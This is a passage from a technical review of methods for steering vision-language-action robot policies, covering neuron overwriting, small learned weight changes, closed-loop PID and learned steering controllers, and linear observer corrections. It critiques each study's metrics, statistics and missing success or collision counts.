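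Overwriting the "fast" neurons moved the arm 27.7% further on average than overwriting the "slow" ones, and 148.5% further in the most extreme setting. Because both conditions were steered, the average doesn't show that either one sped the arm up. The gap would have been 25% if the "slow" neurons had cut movement by a fifth and the "fast" neurons had had no effect.

The paper reports ten matched comparisons, all significant at p < 0.001, with effect sizes from −0.091 to 1.419 standard deviations. The negative value presumably means that the "fast" arm moved slightly less than the "slow" one in one comparison. An effect that small would rarely reach p < 0.001 with 100 rollouts per setting, so the test may have counted every control step as a separate observation. Steps in the same rollout are closely related, so treating them as independent makes p-values too small.

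In a second test, Häon and colleagues examined where in the network the "up" neurons matter. They took them from the first half of the layers, the second half, or the whole network, with three group sizes and six strengths for each. The average displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 for early layers, 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers. Late neurons alone therefore produced nearly as much displacement as neurons from the whole network, which fits the idea that concepts of movement are represented near the output.

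This displacement may not have been upward. Later researchers using the same family of simulated tasks treat x and y as horizontal and z as height. Unless the Berkeley group had relabelled the axes, its test of "up" measured horizontal movement.

Häon and colleagues count 78 variations in simulation on their project page, which matches the 24 settings of the first test plus the 54 of the second, but they report no task success rate for any of them. Displacement alone can't distinguish a faster robot from a malfunctioning one, because an arm that drops a mug and then swings about also covers a lot of distance.

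### π0-FAST on a physical arm

The second model was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, as OpenVLA does, instead of using flow matching. It ran on a UR5, a common industrial arm. The model had never been trained on this particular setup and could not do the tasks without fine-tuning, so Häon and colleagues collected their own demonstrations:

- For height, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket 75 times, in equal shares at a low, a medium and a high carrying height.
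- For speed, it put a toy seal on a blue or a white plate 120 times, in equal shares at slow, medium and fast speeds.

The fine-tuned model had seen every behaviour that the steering was supposed to bring out, but the instructions in the training data never mentioned height or speed. This is a sensible way to test whether the network's internal representation of the word "low" connects to low movements, but it doesn't test whether steering can produce movements that the demonstrations lacked.

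For each concept, they took the six neurons whose top ten tokens contained the keywords most often and fixed them at 10. The keywords for "slow" were "slow" and "safe", and those for "fast" were "fast" and "risk". As a result, three of the six "slow" neurons are really "safe" neurons. After the first few entries, the top tokens for one of the six "low" neurons are mostly names from computer code, such as "PerformLayout".

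The experiment compared the steered arm with three controls: no steering, six randomly chosen neurons fixed at 10, and a changed instruction such as "low place penguin in basket". Each variant had ten rollouts. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest trajectories and steering the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements, while fixing the random neurons made little difference. Changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering the "low" and "slow" neurons.

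Steering with the "high" and "fast" neurons had almost no effect compared with no steering. The researchers suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. Alternatively, the neurons might have had no influence on height or speed, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. However, the project page has a demonstration in which the arm works faster with the "fast" neurons on.

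In the speed test, the computer calculated the actions for every variant from the same camera images, but the arm carried out only the unsteered ones. Using the same images made the variants directly comparable. However, the arm never moved at the slower speed, so the test doesn't show whether it could still grasp the seal when slowed down, or how errors would build up once the steered actions changed the camera images.

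Two of the controls were also weak. All the random steering used the same six neurons, and a different random set could have had a larger effect. The changed instructions added unfamiliar words before a sentence that was identical in all the penguin demonstrations, so training had done little to make the model respond to the added words. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) suggests a more general reason why prompts may have little effect. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another VLA, the instruction contributed weakly to the movements compared with the images or the robot's joint readings, even though the models' activations clearly contained the requested target.

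Häon and colleagues report no task success rate for the physical tests either. They list as a limitation that a group of neurons can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". A success rate would have been the simplest way to tell these two apart.

### A test that counted successes

*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) confirms that the Berkeley paper doesn't report task success. It measures both task success and height while steering with "up" neurons.

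They used a different policy, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens in chunks of eight. Its developers had trained it on demonstrations of all 130 LIBERO tasks, then by reinforcement learning with rewards for completing tasks. The original test used an OpenVLA fine-tuned on a single suite. As Häon and colleagues themselves observed, a neuron's meaning can shift between versions of a model, so the new test is not an exact replication.

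Tcheng and Zhu wanted the robot to carry objects higher, and defined carry height so that hovering couldn't raise the score. Carry height is the average height of the end effector while the gripper is closed and the object is moving, weighted by the horizontal distance covered. If the arm travels 1 cm at a height of 10 cm, 3 cm at a height of 20 cm, and then hovers at 30 cm, the carry height is (1·10 + 3·20 + 0·30)/4 = 17.5 cm.

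They convert this to a style score, which makes tasks comparable:

style = (carry height − usual carry height) / spread

The usual height is the median over successful unsteered rollouts of the same task, and the spread is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those rollouts. On the two main tasks, the spread is about 22 mm, so a style score of +1 means carrying the object that much higher than usual, which is almost the full range of the robot's normal variation.

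The two main tasks were to put a bowl on top of a cabinet and to put it on a plate. The other eight tasks in the LIBERO-Goal suite tested whether the robot could still do everything else. Each policy attempted all ten tasks from 50 starting states.

| Policy | Change in carry height, two main tasks | Success, two main tasks | Success, eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 99% | 96% |
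| "high" added to the instruction | +0.09 (about 2 mm) | 100% | 96% |
| 20 "up" neurons fixed at 10 | −0.31 (about −7 mm) | 88% | 63% |
| 20 "up" neurons fixed at 20 | none to measure | 0% | 2% |

Overwriting the "up" neurons at a strength of 10 made the robot carry the bowl slightly lower and reduced its successes on the other tasks by a third. At a strength of 20, the policy stopped working, even though the twenty overwritten neurons are fewer than one in ten thousand of the network's neurons.

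The damage was uneven. In one of the eight other tasks, putting the bowl on the stove, the robot still succeeded in 98% of rollouts at a strength of 10 and carried the bowl about 3 mm higher. At a strength of 20, it succeeded in 16%.

This failure occurred in more than one model. Babu and colleagues, who vary the steering strength during the task, also tested fixed strengths on OpenVLA. Steering height at a strength of 20 cut average success from 71% to 27%.

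Tcheng and Zhu tested only one list of neurons, at strengths of 10 and 20, while the original simulations used strengths as low as 2. A lower strength or a better list might have done less damage. But the height fell at a strength of 10, and there is no obvious reason why using the same neurons at a lower strength would raise it much.

Adding "high" to the instruction was harmless and nearly useless. Two millimetres is well within the robot's normal variation.

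### Learning a small weight change instead

Tcheng and Zhu then use the robot's measured behaviour to determine the change. Their method alters the weights, so it is training rather than activation steering, but it trains very few parameters.

It builds on the fact that any weight matrix W can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by how strongly W connects them. The method, called TinyLoRA, keeps only the two strongest pairs from each feed-forward matrix and learns how to remix them:

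ΔW = U·Σ·(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v₈P₈)·Vᵀ

V contains the two input directions, U contains the two output directions, and Σ contains their strengths. The matrices P₁ to P₈ are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the coefficients v₁ to v₈. Each of the 32 layers has its own eight coefficients, which gives 256 trainable numbers in a model with 7 billion weights.

They trained these numbers on the two main tasks in two ways. Both rewarded carry height in successful rollouts, with a penalty when the success rate fell below 90%:

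- **Evolutionary search** (CMA-ES) draws 24 candidate sets of numbers, scores each on ten rollouts, and draws the next 24 closer to the best ones. It never looks at which action in a rollout helped.
- **A policy-gradient method** (GRPO) runs eight rollouts from the same starting state and makes the actions from the better ones more likely.

Under the stated settings, optimizing 256 numbers would take about 61,000 simulated rollouts with evolutionary search and 12,800 with the policy-gradient method. Häon and colleagues' method needs no rollouts to choose its neurons.

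| 256 learned numbers | Change in carry height, cabinet task | Change in carry height, plate task | Success, two main tasks | Success, eight other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | +120 mm | +135 mm | 92% | 24% |
| Policy gradient | +85 mm | +44 mm | 93% | 54% |

The gains were far larger than any from the "up" neurons or the prompt. They also appeared when the robot put the bowl on the stove, a task it had not practised with this reward. It carried the bowl 74 mm higher after evolutionary search, with 80% success, and 54 mm higher after the policy-gradient method, with 98% success. The effect was weak for tasks with a wine bottle or several steps.

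But the robot lost some of its other skills. It completed 24% of the eight other tasks after evolutionary search, compared with 63% after the "up" neurons were fixed at 10.

Tcheng and Zhu recovered much of this loss by shrinking the change after training. They multiplied all 256 numbers by a constant α between 0 and 1, which scales down the whole weight change, much like lowering the steering strength, and needs no new training. With α = 0.60, the policy-gradient version carried objects 32 mm higher on average instead of 65 mm, but its success on the eight other tasks rose from 54% to 93%, recovering nearly all of the loss.

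After the researchers scaled down both changes until the robot completed 90% of the other tasks, the policy-gradient change raised the carry height by 1.65 style units (about 36 mm), and the evolutionary one raised it by only 0.45 (about 10 mm). They attribute this gap to the policy gradient's use of information about individual actions, which helps more as the number of trainable values grows. They also note that the two methods used different amounts of training and slightly different rewards.

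These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Training used all 50 starting states of the two main tasks, and the evaluation used 50 starts per task, so nothing indicates that the 92% and 93% were measured on new starting positions. The 93% on the other tasks comes from trying a range of scales on those same tasks. Each configuration had only one training run, and everything took place in simulation.

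### Word meaning and measured behaviour

The vocabulary method labels a neuron "up" because its value vector raises the score of the word "up", and the procedure does not involve the arm. In instructions to a robot, "up" often appears in "pick up", so a neuron linked to the word may have more to do with grasping than with height. One of the listed "up" neurons also raises the scores of "coming" and "forth", which suggests that the word has several uses in the network. The link between the neuron and the movement is a hypothesis that experimenters have to test for each model.

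The hypothesis is sometimes right. In π0-FAST, overwriting the "low" neurons lowered the arm, while overwriting six random neurons did not. The hypothesis can also fail, as in Tcheng and Zhu's result, where the height changed in the wrong direction.

Choosing a direction by measured behaviour removes that guess, because the training keeps whatever made the arm carry the bowl higher. It also keeps any side effects the reward doesn't measure. The reward covered height and success on two tasks with a bowl. The robot still performed well on those two tasks, but its performance on most of the others collapsed.

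The two methods differ in more than how the direction was chosen. Tcheng and Zhu also switched from activations to weights, and they used thousands of rollouts to tune one method and none to tune the other, so part of the advantage may come from the tuning. Neither group ran a fairer test of word meaning, which would fix 20 neurons chosen by their words, apply the same intervention to 20 chosen because fixing them raised the arm in trial rollouts, and compare height and success at several strengths.

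Choosing neurons by behaviour wouldn't by itself protect the robot's other skills either. Tcheng and Zhu cite a finding from Grant, Zhao and Wang's *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) that changing even one sparse autoencoder feature can substantially reduce task success.

Neither group counted collisions or other violations, and those counts matter most for safety. A bowl that travels 12 cm higher would also fall further if dropped.

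## Adjusting steering strength during the task with feedback control

In the neuron experiments, the steering strength stayed constant throughout each rollout. The drawback of this open-loop steering is that the strength does not depend on what the arm is doing. In closed-loop steering, software measures the arm's height or speed during the task and adjusts the strength to match.

Babu and colleagues built a closed-loop method called CTRL-STEER and tested it mainly on OpenVLA in simulation. Like Häon and colleagues, they overwrite neurons chosen by the words most associated with them, in this case ten neurons. But they compute a new value at every control step, using either a PID controller (a standard formula from control engineering) or a small network trained by reinforcement learning.

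They aimed to make the arm move higher or faster. They did not test slowing it down, which is what most safety rules would require.

### Why one image does not contain speed

The single camera image that OpenVLA receives at each step shows how high the gripper is but not how fast it is moving, because measuring speed requires positions from at least two times. Babu and colleagues therefore conclude that a single forward pass cannot compute the arm's speed. A neuron may still be more active in fast rollouts, perhaps because the arm moves fastest over certain parts of the table, but increasing that neuron's activation won't necessarily make the arm faster.

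The argument holds for the arm's past speed but is weaker for its next speed, because OpenVLA outputs a change in position for each control step. At 20 commands a second, a change of 0.5 cm per command means 10 cm/s, and a change of 1 cm means 20 cm/s. Neurons that favour the tokens for larger changes could therefore speed the arm up without any record of the past. But one image doesn't show whether the arm has already reached the right speed, so that has to be measured outside the network. A policy whose inputs include several past images or joint velocities would not have this limitation.

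### The PID controller

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of the formula. At each control step, software measures the height or speed c and subtracts it from the target c*, which gives the error e = c* − c. The steering strength is then

α = K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·(e − previous e)

where Σe is the sum of the errors so far. Babu and colleagues set the gains K_P, K_I and K_D to 4.0, 0.5 and 1.0. They limit α to the range from 0 to 20, because stronger interventions had damaged task performance, and they give all ten neurons the same α.

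The proportional term makes the steering stronger the further the arm is from its target. On its own, it usually leaves the arm short of the target. Suppose a strength of 2 is just enough to stop the policy from lowering the arm. With a gain of 4, the proportional term produces that strength when the error is 0.5 m, so the arm settles half a metre below the target. The integral term removes this remaining error because it grows for as long as the error lasts. The derivative term weakens the steering when the error is shrinking quickly, so that the arm does not overshoot.

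Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same three terms for language models in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. They show that adding a difference-of-means vector amounts to proportional control, which leaves a steady error when something keeps disturbing the activations. However, their controller corrects activations from one layer of the network to the next and never measures the finished text, so their stability results do not carry over to a moving arm.

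### One step of the calculation

For height, the target is twice the gripper's starting height. If the gripper starts at 1.05 m in the simulator's coordinates, the target is 2.10 m and the first error is 1.05 m.

The formula in the paper sums the errors from the start of the rollout, but Babu and colleagues also give a "control horizon" of 20 steps without explaining how the two fit together. Assume that the sum covers the latest 20 steps and that the arm has stayed at 1.05 m throughout. Then

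α = 4.0 · 1.05 + 0.5 · (20 · 1.05) + 1.0 · 0 = 4.2 + 10.5 + 0 = 14.7

If the arm rises by 1 cm in the next step, the error falls to 1.04 m, the sum to 20.99 and the derivative term to −0.01, so α becomes about 14.6. Even if the arm climbed to 1.25 m and stayed there, α would fall only to 11.9. On this reading, the PID controller for height works much like a fixed strength between 12 and 16.

If the sum instead covers the whole rollout, α reaches its limit of 20 after 31 steps, about a second and a half. It then stays there, a problem called windup, because the sum can shrink only when the arm is above its target, and no unsteered arm ever got that high. A fixed strength of 20 ruined OpenVLA's performance and the PID controller did not, so the sum more likely covers a 20-step window.

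The strength also depends on which height the simulator treats as zero. In the LIBERO-Object suite, recorded heights are around 0.2 m instead of 1 m. An arm that starts at 0.25 m there has an error of 0.25 m, so the same calculation with the same gains gives a strength of 3.5.

The target speed is 30 cm/s, and unsteered arms average about 14 cm/s. The PID controller's good success rate suggests that the software measured the error in metres per second, because in cm/s the proportional term alone would be 64 and α would be at its limit from the start. An error in metres per second gives a strength of only about 2.2. That is weaker than any fixed strength in the paper's comparison, so it would be surprising if it changed the speed much.

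CTRL-STEER replaces a neuron's activation with α, so at the lower limit of 0 it switches the neuron off instead of keeping the value the network computed. The controller therefore has no setting that leaves the policy unchanged.

### The learned controller

A PID controller reacts to height or speed and has no information about the task. Babu and colleagues therefore also trained a small network with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to choose the strengths. At each step, its inputs are:

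- the activations of the ten neurons
- how much each activation changed since the previous step
- the ten strengths it chose at the previous step
- the fraction of the rollout's time that has passed.

From these 31 numbers it outputs a separate strength for each neuron. The reward at each step is

r = r_steer + λ · r_task

where r_steer is the arm's current height or speed, r_task is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much completion counts. For height, the researchers tried λ values of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000.

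This reward increases with height, with no target, and is added at every step. If the arm works at about 1.05 m and a rollout ends when the task is complete, finishing at step 200 gives a total of 210 plus λ, while hovering for all 900 steps without finishing gives 945. Hovering therefore gives more reward when λ is 500 (945 against 710), while finishing gives more when λ is 1,000 (1,210 against 945). These totals are rough because PPO normally discounts later rewards, which reduces the advantage of hovering. Still, the balance between steering and success depends heavily on λ, and Babu and colleagues do not report which value produced their main results.

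They trained a separate controller for each task, which gives up much of the convenience of steering. Forty tasks and two steered quantities would require 80 controllers, and a new instruction would require training another one, with many practice rollouts and a signal for success.

Each network began by imitating the PID controller. Without that start, the learned controller for speed completed 71.0% of tasks on average across the four LIBERO suites, about the same as with no steering. (The paper's main text gives a larger drop, from 75% to 65%, which does not match its own results for the suites.)

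### The microwave task

The paper's main example is putting a mug in a microwave. Without steering, the arm follows a low path and fails to place the mug properly. With a fixed steering strength, the arm hits the top of the microwave. The learned controller raises the arm on the way and lowers the strength while the mug goes in.

The controller does not receive the camera image or the microwave's position as input, so its signal to reduce steering must come from the ten activations, which depend on the image, or from the time step. Because each controller is trained on a single task, a fixed schedule such as "steer less after step 200" could be enough. That schedule would fail if the microwave were somewhere else or if someone interrupted the robot.

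Across 20 rollouts of this task in the height test, the robot succeeded in 50% whether it used no steering, the best fixed strength, the PID controller or the learned controller. The gripper's mean height was 1.06 m without steering and 1.07 m with each of the three steering methods.

### Success across the four suites

The table shows averages over LIBERO's Long, Goal, Object and Spatial suites. In the area column, the height threshold is midway between the lowest and highest points the gripper can reach.

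| Method | Success, height test | Area above height threshold | Success, speed test | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.4% | 96.2 | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed strength 5 | 70.8% | 91.5 | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed strength 10 | 71.3% | 101.6 | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed strength 20 | 27.4% | 106.7 | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 97.7 | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 96.1 | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

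A fixed strength of 20 breaks the policy, as it did in Tcheng and Zhu's test, while both controllers keep success at or above the unsteered level. This is the paper's main claim. The damage at 20 is much worse in the speed test than in the height test, which suggests that the two tests overwrote different neurons. However, the paper describes only one way of choosing neurons, based on direction words such as "up", "down" and "left".

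However, comparing the controllers with a fixed strength of 20 overstates their advantage. At a fixed strength of 10 in the height test, or 5 in the speed test, the robot also succeeded about as often as without steering. When Babu and colleagues picked the best of the fixed strengths separately for each task, the height-test results averaged 75.6%, slightly above the learned controller's 73.9%. Picking the best of several scores inflates the average a little, but the learned controller was also tuned to each task.

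The gains over the unsteered policy are small for the size of the experiment. Each method has 800 rollouts, 20 on each of 40 tasks, so a difference of about 4 points in success rate between two methods could be chance. The learned controller gains 2.5 points in the height test and 4.7 in the speed test. The 4.7 figure depends on a reported 66.5% success rate in the Long suite, but the ten task results printed for that suite average 58.0%, exactly the unsteered rate. With 58.0%, the overall average would be 74.0% and the gain 2.6 points.

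The unsteered policy also scored below OpenVLA's usual published results. *PLaW-VLA* (2026), which is about a different model, lists OpenVLA at 76.5% on average over the same four suites and 88.4% on Object, where the unsteered policy here scored 72%. The learned controllers therefore raise this copy of OpenVLA to roughly the level other laboratories report without steering.

### How much steering took place

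The area and speed columns suggest that the learned controller protected task success on LIBERO by barely steering. Its area above the threshold is 96.1, against 96.2 unsteered, and its mean speed is within 0.1 cm/s of the unsteered speed. On the Goal suite alone, the area fell from 107.8 to 99.8 with the learned controller, while the mean speed was 14.04 cm/s, against 14.02 unsteered. The gripper was 6 mm higher on average, but its mean height varied by about 5 cm between rollouts in that suite.

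Babu and colleagues attribute the lower area to the controller reducing the intervention when steering conflicts with the task. That could explain why the controller steers less than a fixed strength does, but not why an arm steered upwards should spend less time high up than an unsteered one. The simplest explanation is that the steering had almost no effect.

The results are clearer on X-VLA, a different vision-language-action model, again on the Goal suite. The learned controller raised the area from 162 to 400 while success stayed almost level, going from 59% to 60%. A fixed strength of 20 raised the area to 627 but cut success to 25%. The PID controller reached an area of 183 with 60% success.

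But the area grows with time as well as with height. An arm that stays 10 cm above the threshold for 300 steps scores three times as much as one that does so for 100 steps. On X-VLA, the mean height with the learned controller was 1.037 m, slightly below the unsteered 1.041 m, and the 95th percentile was lower too. The fixed strength of 20 gave the largest area and the lowest mean height, probably because failed rollouts continued to the time limit of 900 steps. So at least part of the larger area probably comes from longer rollouts. There is similar evidence from one OpenVLA task, in which the robot moved a bowl from beside a plate onto it. The best fixed strength more than doubled the area, from 78 to 183, but raised the mean height only from 1.04 to 1.05 m. The standard deviation between rollouts was 210, which suggests that a few very long ones caused most of the increase.

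The best evidence for CTRL-STEER comes from simulations in which OpenVLA performed pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot recordings.

| Method | Area above height threshold | Success, height test | Mean speed | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.2 | 40% | 16.9 cm/s | 40% |
| Fixed strength 20 | 48.0 | 12.5% | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 47.3 | 46% | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
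| Learned controller | 48.1 | 47.6% | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

With the learned controller, the arm moved 26% faster on average than the unsteered arm and still completed more tasks. The speed increase is probably real, because longer rollouts would not raise mean speed. However, the arm stayed well below the PID target of 30 cm/s. Babu and colleagues do not state the number of rollouts, so it is hard to judge whether the higher success rate is due to chance.

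None of these tests counted collisions or other violations. One example shows the arm hitting the microwave, but the tables would count that rollout only as a failed task.

### The cost of each step

Without steering, OpenVLA took 0.187 seconds per control step on the researchers' hardware. The PID controller raised this to 0.202 seconds (8% more) and the learned controller to 0.209 seconds (12% more). Overwriting neurons with a fixed value already added about 5%, so the controllers themselves added only about 3 and 7 percentage points.

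The extra time did no harm in simulation because a simulator waits for the next command, but a physical arm does not. The learned controller lowers the rate from 5.3 commands a second to 4.8, which is below the five a second expected by the robot controller that OpenVLA's developers used.

### Closed-loop editing in teams of drones

Closed-loop steering had a much larger effect on a different kind of policy. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steered a policy that flies eight simulated quadrotors (small drones with four rotors) to their goals among obstacles. The policy is not a VLA, since its inputs are positions, velocities and distances instead of images and instructions. At each step, a learned controller scales and shifts a few sparse-autoencoder features. Steering cut the average error in following a set speed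 profile from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s. One reason for the larger effect may be that this controller receives the speed error it has to reduce, while CTRL-STEER's learned controller does not. Steering did not improve safety in any of the three tasks, measured as the share of episodes without a collision over 1,000 simulated layouts. That share went from 99.0% to 98.7% for speed profiles, from 99.5% to 98.5% for flying in formation, and from 99.1% to 96.5% for staying out of view of cameras (collisions in 35 episodes instead of 9). The paper gives no formal guarantee of safety and does not test the method on a VLA.

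The group's earlier method did target collisions. *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise activations that tend to come shortly before a crash. When the classifier detects one, a second network replaces it with a prediction of what it would be ten steps closer to the crash, so that the policy takes evasive action earlier. Over 2,600 simulated layouts, collisions fell from 5,623 to 583, and the share of drones that reached their goals safely rose from 58% to 64%. The researchers chose only layouts where the unedited policy crashed, so these results do not show how often editing causes a crash where there would have been none. They expect this to be rare, since the classifier was right on 99.3% of safe flights.

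The choice of which activations to edit mattered more than anything else they varied. The 30 activations are divided into separate blocks for the drone's own motion, its neighbours and the obstacles, and they got the good result by leaving the block for the drone's own motion unedited. When they edited all 30, collisions rose to 67,951, about twelve times as many as with no editing. A VLA's residual stream isn't divided into blocks like these, so an engineer who wanted to protect the arm's own motion in the same way would first have to find where the network represents it.

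## Keeping a predicted quantity within limits with the smallest change

Estimating the arm's position and movements from a VLA's activations is one way to find where the model represents them. Buurmeijer and colleagues fit a formula, which they call an observer, that estimates such a quantity from the activations after one layer. If the estimate is within limits chosen by the user, they leave the activations unchanged. Otherwise, they make the smallest change that brings the estimate to the nearest limit.

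The method comes from work on language models. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) used it in *LiSeCo* to keep the estimated toxicity or sentiment of a text within a set range, and Amo Alonso also worked on the VLA version. They distinguish steering, which pushes a model in some direction without guaranteeing the result, from control, which enforces a stated limit. Their limit applies to the activations, and they note that extending it to the text itself requires rigid assumptions. Similarly, limiting a VLA's activations does not by itself guarantee limits on the arm's movement.

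### Reading the robot's state and next movement

The observers estimate two kinds of quantity. One is the robot's state, which consists of the gripper's position (three numbers), its orientation (three numbers) and how far it is open. The other is the action, the change in each of these seven numbers. For any one of them, the observer is

reading = wᵀh + b

where h is the activation after a given layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product wᵀh multiplies matching entries of w and h and adds up the results.

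To train an observer, the researchers run recorded images and instructions through the unmodified model and save the activations. They then fit w and b to predict the recorded state or action from each activation. They repeat this at every layer and keep the best layer for each quantity. The observers for position and orientation output a continuous number, and the gripper observer classifies the gripper as open or closed.

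The paper's training formula doesn't fit this description because it takes the logarithm of the reading, which is undefined for negative values such as a movement of −1 cm. Buurmeijer and colleagues describe the task as regression, so they probably used an ordinary regression loss for the continuous quantities.

Buurmeijer and colleagues compare the observers' accuracy with that of a baseline that always predicts the training average or, for the gripper, the more common class. The observers recover states and actions well for π0.5 on LIBERO. The evidence is weaker for OpenVLA. In one version of the paper, the researchers describe its states and actions as linearly observable too, but in the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference they write that a linear formula separates action-related quantities poorly in OpenVLA. They attribute the difference to the models' designs, but the data may also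 have played a part, because they tested OpenVLA on recordings from BridgeData V2 instead of LIBERO.

When the policy receives the robot's joint readings as input, recovering the current state is less impressive than recovering the next action, because the observer may just be reproducing that input.

### The smallest correction

Suppose the reading is above an upper limit c. The correction δ should be as short as possible while satisfying

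wᵀ(h + δ) + b ≤ c

Any δ is the sum of a part tw, which points along w, and a part r at right angles to w. The part r makes δ longer without changing the reading, because wᵀr = 0, so the shortest correction has r = 0. The part tw changes the reading by t‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. The shortest correction stops as soon as the reading reaches the limit, which means that t‖w‖² = c − wᵀh − b. Therefore

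δ = (c − wᵀh − b)·w / ‖w‖² if the reading is above c, and δ = 0 otherwise.

Buurmeijer and colleagues use the same formula with c as the upper limit, and a matching one for readings below a lower limit. (Their paper writes the observer as Wx + b in one equation and Wᵀx + b in another, but only the second has the right dimensions.)

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0, h = (1, 1) and c = 5. The reading is 3 + 4 = 7, which is 2 too high, and ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. The correction is

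δ = −2 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.24, −0.32)

The new activation is (0.76, 0.68), and its reading is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5. The correction has a length of 0.4. Changing only the second number would also bring the reading to 5 but would take a change of 0.5.

A fixed steering vector of (−0.24, −0.32) would lower every reading by 2, which is right for a reading of 7, too little for 10, and unnecessary for 4. At layer 9 of both models, Buurmeijer and colleagues found that readings spread beyond the limits without steering and after a fixed-size push, but stayed inside them after the correction. The formula guarantees that corrected readings stay inside, so the result confirms that the software works but provides no evidence about the arm's behavior.

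"Smallest" refers to the length of the change in activations. Two changes of equal length can have very different effects on the later layers, so the smallest correction may not disturb the robot's behaviour the least.

The formula also handles only one quantity at a time. Suppose a second observer for the same layer has weights (4, 3). The correction above would lower this observer's reading too, by 0.24 · 4 + 0.32 · 3 = 1.92. If the first observer estimates height and the second speed, limiting the height would also slow the arm, or only lower its estimated speed.

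### Three limits on a simulated arm

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the method on the ten tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite, with ten rollouts per task for each method. They compared it with leaving the policy unsteered and with changing the instruction.

| Quantity | Limit | Limit satisfied | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Stay open, or stay closed | Near perfect | Above 90% |
| Height | Stay below, or above, the starting height for the first 15 steps | Near perfect | Modest drop |
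| Speed | Stay below, or above, the median training speed for the first 25 steps | Reliable for slowing down, less accurate for speeding up | Almost unchanged |

The unsteered and prompted robots had an advantage in the gripper test because they started with the gripper already in the required position. The researchers suggest that the drop in the height test would disappear in a policy that recovers well from unusual positions. For speed, they suspect the training data contained too few fast movements. Häon and colleagues' physical test showed the same pattern.

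The height and speed results come from rollouts in the simulator, so they are better evidence than the readings at layer 9. They also include slowing the robot, which CTRL-STEER's developers did not test. But the limits applied for only 15 or 25 steps, which is 0.75 or 1.25 seconds at 20 commands a second, while a Spatial task has a time limit of 11 seconds. The researchers kept these periods short so that the robot could still finish the task.

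In the first second, the arm is usually still approaching the object, so it has plenty of time to recover. The test may also have involved very few corrections. If the policy carried out 16 actions from each chunk, as π0 did on its slower arms, it would run only once in the first 15 steps. The 10 cm limit on lifting a carried object, from another version of the paper, matters later in the task.

With 100 rollouts per method, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. None of the three tests counted collisions. All the results are from simulation, although the introduction to this version mentions real-world experiments.

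The correction takes very little computing time. It makes one pass over the entries of h to get the reading and another to apply the change. For a vector of 2,048 numbers, this takes a few thousand multiplications, in a network with billions of weights. This is consistent with the 1% overhead that the group measured on π0.5.

### Why a limit on the reading may not limit the movement

Buurmeijer and colleagues define a quantity as controllable if an edit at one layer brings it into the desired range after the remaining layers have run. Their formula, however, constrains only the value read at the edited layer, which does not by itself ensure that the arm stays within the limits. They leave safety guarantees and bounds on the effects of their edits to future work.

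**The observer has to be accurate.** The correction places the reading exactly on the limit, so an error in the reading can leave the true quantity over it. If the observer's errors are as often too high as too low, the true quantity will still be over the limit in about half of the corrected steps, even if the correction moves it by exactly as much as the reading. An engineer can allow for this by setting a stricter limit. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, a limit 1 cm stricter would reduce that share to about 2%.

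The engineer would have to measure the errors on steered rollouts, because Buurmeijer and colleagues state that their approach carries over from text to robots only while the robot's inputs stay close to the observer's training data. They also tried to check robustness, meaning whether a small change in the activations could cause a large change in the reading. For a linear observer, the formula implies that a change of length ε moves the reading by at most ε‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), a change of length 0.1 moves it by at most 0.5. This bound does not show whether the reading is correct.

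**Moving along w has to change the action in the intended direction.** An observer finds a pattern that accompanies the quantity, but the later layers may use that pattern differently or not at all. Suppose one activation stores the arm's current height, 12 cm, and the later layers calculate the next movement as 15 cm minus that height, because the robot learned to carry objects at 15 cm. Without a correction, the arm rises 3 cm to 15 cm. If the upper limit is 10 cm, the correction changes the stored 12 to 10, so the network outputs a rise of 5 cm and the arm goes to 17 cm. The observer was accurate and the corrected reading was within the limit, but the arm ended up further above the limit than it would have without the correction.

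Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found effects of this kind in OpenVLA-OFT, the variant of OpenVLA that turns its last activations into continuous movements with a small network called the action head. They used one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. An ordinary linear observer accounted for 96% of the variation in the white mug's current height in new rollouts. They then changed the activations along each observer's direction, keeping the scene the same, and ran the resulting eight actions in the simulator.

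For comparison, they built a second kind of direction. They trained a formula that uses the activations and the actions to predict the quantity after the eight actions, then traced back through the action head to find the change in the activations that would alter the actions so as to raise the prediction. The table gives the median difference in the quantity between a push of strength +8 and one of −8, over 20 new states for each quantity. Positive numbers mean the push moved the quantity in the intended direction.

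| Quantity to increase | Ordinary observer's direction | Direction through the action head |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | −4.2 mm | +9.8 mm |
| White mug's height | −2.2 mm | +12.9 mm |
| Yellow-and-white mug's height | −2.1 mm | +11.2 mm |
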